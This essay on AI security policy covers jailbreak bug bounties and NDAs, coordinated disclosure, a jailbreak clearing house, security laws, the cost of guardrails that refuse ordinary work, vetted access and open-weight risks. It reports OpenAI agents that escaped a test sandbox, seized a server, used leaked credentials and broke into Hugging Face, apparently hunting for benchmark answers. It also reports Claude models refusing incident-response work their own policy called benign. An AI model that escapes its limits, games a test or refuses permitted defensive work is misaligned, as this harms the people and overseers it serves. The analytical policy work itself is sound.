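OpenAI treats jailbreaks differently from other flaws. It raised the rewards in its conventional security programme in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that an exceptional critical finding can now earn a base reward of up to $100,000, plus bonuses. A separate public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, covers abuse that isn't a security vulnerability in the usual sense. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that this programme accepts prompt injection attacks that hijack an agent if they work at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks.

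The programme also requires that OpenAI be able to fix a finding through a clear set of steps. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This requirement may partly explain why OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, since many have no complete fix. The programme explicitly excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce what a search engine would easily find. That is sensible, since paying for them would overwhelm the staff with reports, but it doesn't justify rejecting a jailbreak that unlocks something dangerous.

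OpenAI runs restricted programmes for those. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* describes its Bio Bug Bounty, which began as a limited challenge for GPT-5.5 and became permanent with GPT-5.6. The top reward goes to researchers who find a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards. They must apply, meet OpenAI's criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before starting.

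Anthropic has a similar closed programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the open channel after the government had forced it to withdraw the model. They may be right about the motive, but secrecy is also easier to justify for biology than for cybersecurity. A working answer about a pathogen stays dangerous after the developer repairs the guardrail, whereas many answers about a software flaw lose their value once someone repairs the software.

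| Developer | Programme | Jailbreaks accepted? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | No | Open to the public |
| OpenAI | Bio Bug Bounty | Yes, for biology | Application and NDA; up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic | Weapons bounty | Yes, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Application and NDA |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 cyber programme | Yes, for cybersecurity | Open to anyone without an NDA; unpaid |
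| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Vulnerability programmes, where they exist | No | Limited to conventional security flaws |

Even the open programme has limits. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts itself, and doesn't count a prompt that makes Claude reveal them as a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, by contrast, accepts reports of models revealing the company's confidential information.

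xAI tells people to send model problems to an email address, the one from which Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Neither option has a place to describe the method behind the answer, and neither promises a response. A thumbs-down may be adequate for one bad answer, but it is a poor way to report a technique that produces hundreds of them.

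### What researchers promise not to say

The NDAs still apply after a flaw is fixed. Anthropic's weapons-related programme forbids participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Gleave and Barton-Cooper object that a researcher who signs may never be able to tell the public that the flaw existed. The terms also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, or to tell a government.

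Some secrecy is justified. A prompt that extracts weapons instructions is dangerous while it works, and the instructions stay dangerous after it stops working. But these dangers don't justify hiding that a flaw existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to deal with it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest NDAs that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. This would protect the public about as well as the present terms, and the main drawback for developers would be some embarrassment.

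They also list ways the present system can fail. Researchers who dislike the terms may stay away, as some commenters on the technology forum Hacker News said they would when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 programme. Others may publish what they find, out of frustration or to force a quick repair. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak instead.

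Developers may have a legal reason to avoid receiving reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help people who later sue a developer for negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest this as one explanation for unanswered reports, though they have no direct evidence of this in any particular case. A law could reverse the incentive by treating an ignored report as worse than an acknowledged one.

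### Coordinated disclosure

Software security had the same quarrel decades ago. Companies wanted researchers to keep quiet, and researchers published flaws because companies ignored them. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, which usually goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and confirms it without harming other people's systems or data.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinator if the company doesn't respond.
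3. The company reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which the researcher stays silent while the company prepares a fix.
5. The company releases the fix.
6. The researcher or the company publishes the details, so that others can protect themselves and learn from the mistake.

The embargo usually lasts weeks or a few months. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. The time limit gives the company a reason to act, because the flaw will become public either way.

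Jailbreaks fit the first two steps fairly well if the developer has a channel for receiving reports. The third is harder because a model's answers vary. An exploit for a software flaw usually works every time under the same conditions, while a jailbreak may work in six attempts out of ten and fail completely after an unannounced update. A useful report therefore has to give the success rate, the number of attempts, the model version and the date.

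Timing an embargo is difficult because one technique may work on models from several developers. Software products that share a component have the same problem, but one group can often repair the component for everyone, whereas each AI developer has to change its own model or classifiers. Suppose five developers have the same weakness and need between one and ten weeks to fix it. Publishing after the first fix exposes the other four, while waiting for the last leaves customers uninformed for ten weeks. If the researcher signed an NDA with the first developer, the others may not know they have a weakness to fix.

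The fifth step assumes that a fix exists. Anthropic's severity scale provides for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. Even in milder cases, a fix may miss reworded versions of the technique or, like the Fable 5 classifier, also block legitimate requests. The two sides would do better to agree beforehand on what counts as fixed, for example a maximum success rate for variants of the attack that the developer hasn't seen.

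Publication also helps users of a hosted model less than it helps users of ordinary software. When a company repairs a program on people's computers, they have to install the update, so they need to be told. When a developer repairs a hosted model, every customer gets the new version at once. This weakens the case for ever publishing the exact prompt, but not the case for publishing the rest, because a bank choosing a model for its customers can use each developer's record.

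### Google's objection

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. It argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a process built around individual reports and quick repairs is unsuitable. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Google is right that no single report will lead to a model that can't be jailbroken, and research on making models more resistant may take years. But Gleave and Barton-Cooper are also right that a developer can often stop a particular technique much sooner. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic trained and deployed a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, though it had unusual motivation to do so.

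Even if Google were right about every jailbreak, it would only have a reason not to promise quick repairs or pay for each report. It could still accept the reports. A developer that knows a dangerous method is circulating can watch for it, suspend accounts that use it and restrict the affected feature while working on a long-term fix. Software companies likewise accept reports of flaws that will take a major redesign to remove.

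### Safe harbours and a shared clearing house

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In March 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed two kinds for AI. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to get the accounts back. The technical kind matters because automated monitoring can't distinguish testers from criminals, and researchers who lose access during a study can't finish it.

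Criminals might claim to be researchers. To reduce this risk, testers could be required to register in advance, use only their own test accounts, report findings promptly and not use any dangerous answers they get. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty already requires researchers to own any account used as the victim in a test. But one developer's promise can't bind prosecutors, or another company whose product contains the same model, so full protection would require a change in the law.

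("Safe harbour" has another meaning in AI policy, where it can refer to protecting developers from lawsuits over harm that their models cause. When Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, lists "no blanket safe harbors" among OpenAI's proposals, the phrase concerns developers' liability and not the treatment of researchers.)

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks that affect several developers. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak on a standard scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how long each company took. They based the idea on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which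 has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

When a jailbreak affects five developers and the researcher who found it has signed an NDA with one of them, a clearing house would handle the report better than any reform at a single company could. Its collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models would be a valuable target for thieves, so it would need strong security. If the developers funded it, its grading might be too lenient, though published statistics and an outside board would reduce that risk. Developers would also have to join, and those that now refuse jailbreak reports have the least reason to.

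Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share information about jailbreaks under an agreement, although outsiders can't see how much they use it. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Researchers with no contacts at a developer can use it to report flaws, but the tool is at an early stage and developers can ignore the reports.

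Executive Order 14409 also sets up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", led by the Treasury. The Cipher Brief describes the clearinghouse's job as coordinating the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, so it appears to be meant for software flaws, not jailbreaks of the models that find them.

### Who has to secure a model

Laws on securing models put most of the burden on large developers. The most direct requirement is in the EU's AI Act, under which developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act doesn't define "adequate". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating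 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

The code covers guardrails as well as weights, and calls for safety measures that can withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. It exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since the marginal risk from theft is then small.

American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

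| Law | Main security duty | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their infrastructure | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty in force since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that covers the security of weights, and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
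| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework and follow it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3 per cent fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, cites Illinois's SB 315 and the other two state measures as signs of a consensus that Congress should turn into national law.

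A law that enforces a company's own framework can't be stricter than the framework. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Many of the commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a measure can consider it, reject it and still keep its promise. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation in California. The scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, and a company may do more than it promises. But the California approach gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less.

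Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the existing duties haven't made security strong enough against the most capable attackers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level. Whether this level of security is "adequate" under EU law is for the regulator to decide. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

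OpenAI has asked for stricter rules too. In August, after its models attacked Hugging Face, it urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its June framework would include security requirements for weights, but in exchange Congress would override state laws on the same subject. That exchange is worth making only if the national rules are at least as strong as the state laws they replace.

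The June framework may also not work as written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the framework lists obligations that actually have to be met in sequence and that depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, a law can require security audits next year, but the results will mean little until auditors agree on how to test a developer's defences.

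The October proposals spread the duty more widely. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, the companies that host and run models, the organisations that offer them to the public, and users. This fits how attacks happen, because different groups control different defences. Only the developer can train a model to resist planted instructions, but the company that builds an email assistant decides what the assistant may send. In the Microsoft case, customers had to keep their access keys safe, while Microsoft was better placed to notice strangers using them.

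The proposal is weakest on users. A hospital with a security department can reasonably have legal duties, but a person who asks an assistant to summarise their mail can't inspect its permissions system or judge its resistance to attack. OpenAI also benefits if others share responsibility for what goes wrong with its models. A fair version would give each group duties in proportion to what it can see and change, so most duties would fall to developers and the companies that build products on their models. As of December 2026, these are non-binding recommendations from a company.

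## What guardrails cost legitimate users, and access for vetted users

A guardrail that stops most attackers also blocks some people doing ordinary work, especially security staff, whose requests often look like an attacker's. In response, developers check who their customers are and relax the guardrails for those who pass, but these checks have drawbacks too.

### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

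In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of the requests that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
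| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

The second category is the hardest to handle. In penetration testing, a company pays someone to break into its systems and report how they did it. Anthropic says the tester differs from a real intruder in who they are and whether they are authorised, and neither is visible in the text of a request. It therefore expects to block such requests until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

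Even the prohibited category includes some defensive work. For example, security teams regularly try to evade their own antivirus software to see whether it would catch an intruder. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders.

Anthropic also blocks many requests that it would prefer to allow, which it calls the "safety margin". A classifier misclassifies some requests, so Anthropic sets the boundary well short of the dangerous ones and allows only requests that look very clearly safe. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, knowing that some users would have harmless requests refused.

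### Why most blocked users are honest

Attackers make up a tiny share of a popular model's users. Suppose 100 of a million requests to a model are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
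| Answered | 1 | 989,901 |

If a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time about both attackers and honest users, and it screens one request from each of a million people, 100 of them attackers, it stops 99 attackers and 9,999 honest users. About 99 of every 100 people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Catching every attacker would stop only one more, while cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would spare about 9,000 honest users.

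An average false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. A cybersecurity classifier will rarely block requests unrelated to security. If 20,000 of the million requests concern security, and all the false positives fall among them, a classifier with an overall false positive rate of 1 per cent blocks half of the legitimate security requests.

### When blocking is worth it

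Whether 9,999 false positives are too many depends on what the 99 attackers would have done. Let *p* be the chance that a request is malicious, *B* the benefit of answering a harmless request, and *H* the harm of answering a malicious one, with benefit and harm in the same units. Answering a request has an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *B* and an expected harm of *p* × *H*. Blocking it has neither. The developer should therefore block when:

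*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Adding *p* × *B* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *H* gives:

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If answering a malicious request does 99 times as much harm as answering a harmless one does good, blocking is better once the chance that a request is malicious exceeds a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. In the example, 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests are malicious, or 0.98 per cent, so answering them would be slightly better. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent and the developer should block all the flagged requests.

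*H* should include only the marginal risk, because blocking a request doesn't prevent harm that the attacker can cause anyway. The table shows how this changes the threshold when the total harm is 99 times the benefit.

| Share of the harm the attacker could cause without the model | *H*, if *B* is 1 | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1% |
| 90% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 50% |
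| All | 0 | Never |

Anthropic applies this reasoning to software flaws. It wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other model can find, but thinks it is beneficial for the model to find and fix flaws that many models can find.

The same correction applies to *B*, because a blocked user who can get equally good help elsewhere loses little. When Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, the user loses only what Fable 5 would have added, provided the older model doesn't refuse the request.

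Nobody can measure *p*, *B* or *H* precisely, and the harm from cyberattacks ranges from a defaced web page to a hospital that can't treat patients. The formula still helps identify what people disagree about. Two people who agree that a request is probably harmless may disagree about blocking it because one of them has a more severe attack in mind.

Developers may also block more than the formula recommends, because for them the harm of answering a request they should have blocked includes damage to their own business. A false positive annoys a customer, while a publicised attack can lead to lawsuits or government action, as Anthropic found when it had to suspend Fable 5.

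### How often guardrails block harmless work

The best published rates come from Anthropic's research on what it calls Constitutional Classifiers. In a 2025 paper, adding them raised the share of real customer requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or 500 per million, for a 2026 successor. But it designed these classifiers mainly to block content about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few customers have a reason to ask about. Cybersecurity is everyday work for many programmers, so refusal rates for cybersecurity requests are probably higher.

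Anthropic says that Fable 5 falls back to the older model in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. This figure includes attacks that the classifiers correctly blocked, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refused to help defenders. It used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students protect practice networks from professional hackers. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same but avoided those words. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about making systems harder to attack, and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware.

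Saying they had permission made the students' requests more likely to fail. But in the logs that Cisco Talos studied, criminals often got help by falsely claiming permission. Models evidently vary in how they treat such claims.

Other evidence is anecdotal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Nobody seems to have tested the claim. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, cited it and argued that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". The formula supports his argument for tasks that a Chinese model does equally well, since the marginal harm is then close to zero, but not for work that only the leading models can do.

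### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of refused defensive work followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents and could install software only through a server called Artifactory.

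OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes earlier warnings. In May, agents had begun leaving one another notes on the Artifactory server, and by late June some had taken control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI then fixed the problems it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

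| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Agents used a new flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others |
| 11–12 July | Agents planted datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run commands, and gained administrator access within 13 hours of first running a command |
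| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents' network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, informed Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym. The customer content they accessed also suggests this, since it consisted only of five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test (Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

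Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions, too many for people to reconstruct by hand in a reasonable time. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the records, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

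The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. It also helped them decode the agents' disguised traffic, which mattered because a company has to know which secrets were stolen to replace them. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the later report, says that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed.

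OpenAI and Hugging Face agree in their accounts of the attack, and OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was using open-source models to investigate. Hugging Face is the only source for the refusals. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the incident. Their review covered only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026) and concentrated on how the agents worked together.

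### Were the refusals a mistake?

The requests fell within what Anthropic itself considers benign. Its list, published earlier that month, includes incident response, log analysis and malware reverse engineering. But the requests were full of prohibited material that the attackers had produced. According to noze, Hugging Face complained that the guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. The fallback to an older model wouldn't have helped much either, since Opus refused too.

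Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed it, and neither company's account shows that the refusals let the attack go further. The delay was probably short because Hugging Face has the hardware and expertise to run a large model. A hospital or small firm in the same position might have had no substitute, so the benefit of answering (*B*) would have been much higher.

Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, draws a broader conclusion. Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues as follows:

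1. A closed model carried out the attack.
2. Guardrails prevented other closed models from helping the defenders.
3. An open-weight model without those guardrails helped.
4. Open-weight models therefore make cyber defence easier, and developers who call them dangerous are wrong.

The second and third premises fit Hugging Face's account, and Ng writes in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his own team had a similar experience. The first premise is true and shows that OpenAI failed to contain its models, but it is weak evidence about guardrails because OpenAI had switched its classifiers off. OpenAI claims the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

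The first half of Ng's conclusion holds for cases like this one, but the second half doesn't follow, since a model that helps defenders without vetting them will also help attackers. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, was more cautious than Ng. It wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

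### Letting vetted users do more

Vetting users gives a developer information about who is sending a request, which changes *p*. Suppose that, among people who ask for a working exploit, 5 per cent of ordinary users are attackers, but only 0.1 per cent of users who have passed a background check are. If the threshold for blocking is 1 per cent, the developer should refuse the ordinary users and help the vetted ones, even though their requests are identical.

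Anthropic reserves its less restricted Mythos models for approved partners, such as the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* tells other organisations that want access to ask the staff who handle their account.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has a public application process. Since August 2026 it has had two tiers, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) says that OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts. OpenAI's description is milder, since it lists code review, patching and general defensive work among the uses of its standard models. As of November 2026, the tiers work like this:

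| Access | Who can apply | What it adds | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nothing | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some older models for incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals for penetration testing and exploit development | Fewer refusals |

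Work like Hugging Face's falls under Daybreak Blue. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. A company that applies during an intrusion may have to wait for a review, and OpenAI does not promise to approve applications or to review them within a set time. Vetted access is therefore most useful to organisations that apply before they need it.

Individuals must prove who they are to get access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a process, run by an outside company called Persona, that uses their government ID, identity checks like those at banks, and signals such as the condition of their device. Organisations describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. Everyone who gets access may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

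According to OpenAI, vetted users can still be blocked if a request looks offensive or is too ambiguous. This makes sense under the blocking rule, because some answers would do so much harm that even a 0.1 per cent chance of malice is too high.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers lose the most. They can't apply for Daybreak Red, so they can't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models, however skilled they are. Daybreak Blue is unavailable in some regions and requires them to be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. Many security researchers publish under pseudonyms, but they would have to give OpenAI and Persona their real names.

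People who fail the check have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or explain it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Someone who loses access this way during an investigation is in the same position as Hugging Face was in July.

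Small security companies face two further obstacles. Members can't pass their access on to their own customers or build it into a product, although OpenAI has a separate programme for partners. They must also cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if anyone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI's contract removes the usual limits on their liability, and this risk is harder for a three-person consultancy to absorb than for a bank.

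To reach some of the groups that might otherwise miss out, OpenAI offers subsidised access to operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Applicants still have to qualify.

Vetting also gives large, established organisations the best defensive tools first. This is a reasonable policy because a flaw in a bank or a power company can affect millions of people, and such organisations are easier to check. But attackers can choose their targets, and organisations too small to qualify may be easier to attack.

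### When someone steals a vetted account

A thief who takes over a vetted account also gets its relaxed guardrails. Such theft is a realistic danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face started with credentials that people had accidentally left in public.

The physical security key is OpenAI's main protection for individuals. It stores a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief can't get into the account with a stolen password or a fake login page. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to start using one. Recovering an account without the key requires a saved recovery code and a 48-hour wait, which gives the owner some time to notice. The key probably helps much less if malware is already running on a computer where the owner has logged in.

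Organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models use a different credential, an API key, a string of characters that a programmer can leave in public code by mistake. OpenAI also requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber, the programme's most restricted model, to come from approved internet addresses, so a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else. OpenAI's help pages don't mention this requirement for the other models.

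A vetted employee can also misuse an account without stealing anything. If a programme has 10,000 members and one in 1,000 is a thief or a dishonest insider, ten attackers have relaxed guardrails. That is few enough to justify helping the other 9,990 with moderately dangerous work, but developers still need to monitor what members do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

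### Identity checks and stored conversations

Vetted users give up privacy to get access. If a company that holds a copy of a user's passport suffers a breach, the user faces a lasting risk, and linking someone's identity to their security research can expose them to pressure from governments or employers. Knowing users' identities lets the developer ban a person instead of just an account.

Monitoring requires developers to store what users write, including many users who have never applied for special access. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all requests and answers for at least 30 days. Its reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests, for example when an attacker splits a project into harmless-looking questions.

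The rule affected businesses with "zero data retention" contracts, under which Anthropic would keep no copy of their conversations. Forrester reported that the rule overrode those contracts for the new models. Consumer plans were unaffected because they already stored conversations. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. The monitoring rule therefore restricted those customers more than any false positive would have.

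At the start of September, Anthropic changed its policy to let customers keep the stored records in cloud storage they control, under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's software still checks the records for misuse. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it worked with more than 100 customers on the design. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

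CX Today's headline is overstated, however. In November, 30 days of storage was still Anthropic's default for all the Fable and Mythos models. Eligible businesses could use the Fable models, but not the Mythos models, without that storage while they waited for the new system.

The new system should remove much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring if it works as described. It may be vulnerable to dishonest customers, though. A company that controls the storage might try to delete or alter the records before Anthropic's software reads them, so the system has to prevent or at least reveal this.

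Storage is a particular problem for the defenders vetted access is supposed to help, because the records of a break-in often contain working passwords and keys, and every additional copy has to be protected. OpenAI's vetted users don't automatically get zero data retention. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, and counted it as a benefit that none of this material left its own systems. Even if Claude had agreed to analyse the attack, Hugging Face would have had to send its stolen credentials to another company, which would have been safe only after replacing them.

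## Open-weight models: when neither weights nor guardrails are protected

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs nobody's approval and can keep its records private, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion. Anyone else who downloads the model, including people who want to misuse it, has the same freedom.

### What a developer gives up

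Most protections for a closed model work only while the developer controls the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how publishing the weights weakens or removes these protections.

| Protection | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | A thief has to break in | Anyone can download them |
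| Classifiers | Run on the developer's servers | Users can leave them off |
| Account monitoring | The developer sees requests and can ban people | The developer sees nothing |
| Trained refusals | Users need a jailbreak | Users can remove them by retraining the model |
| Repair and withdrawal | Apply to everyone at once | Don't affect copies that people already have |

Removing trained refusals takes some skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to run. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models already exist, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

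Users can weaken guardrails by accident too. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data made models less safe. A business that trains a model on its own documents should therefore retest the model's refusals.

Developers permanently lose control of a model when they release its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it.

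### What users gain

Privacy is the most obvious benefit. A hospital or bank can run the model where it keeps its records, even without an internet connection. Pierre Stock of Mistral, which makes open-weight models, says in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on them. He has an interest in saying so, but demand does seem to be growing. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that CNN cites, 76 per cent of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years.

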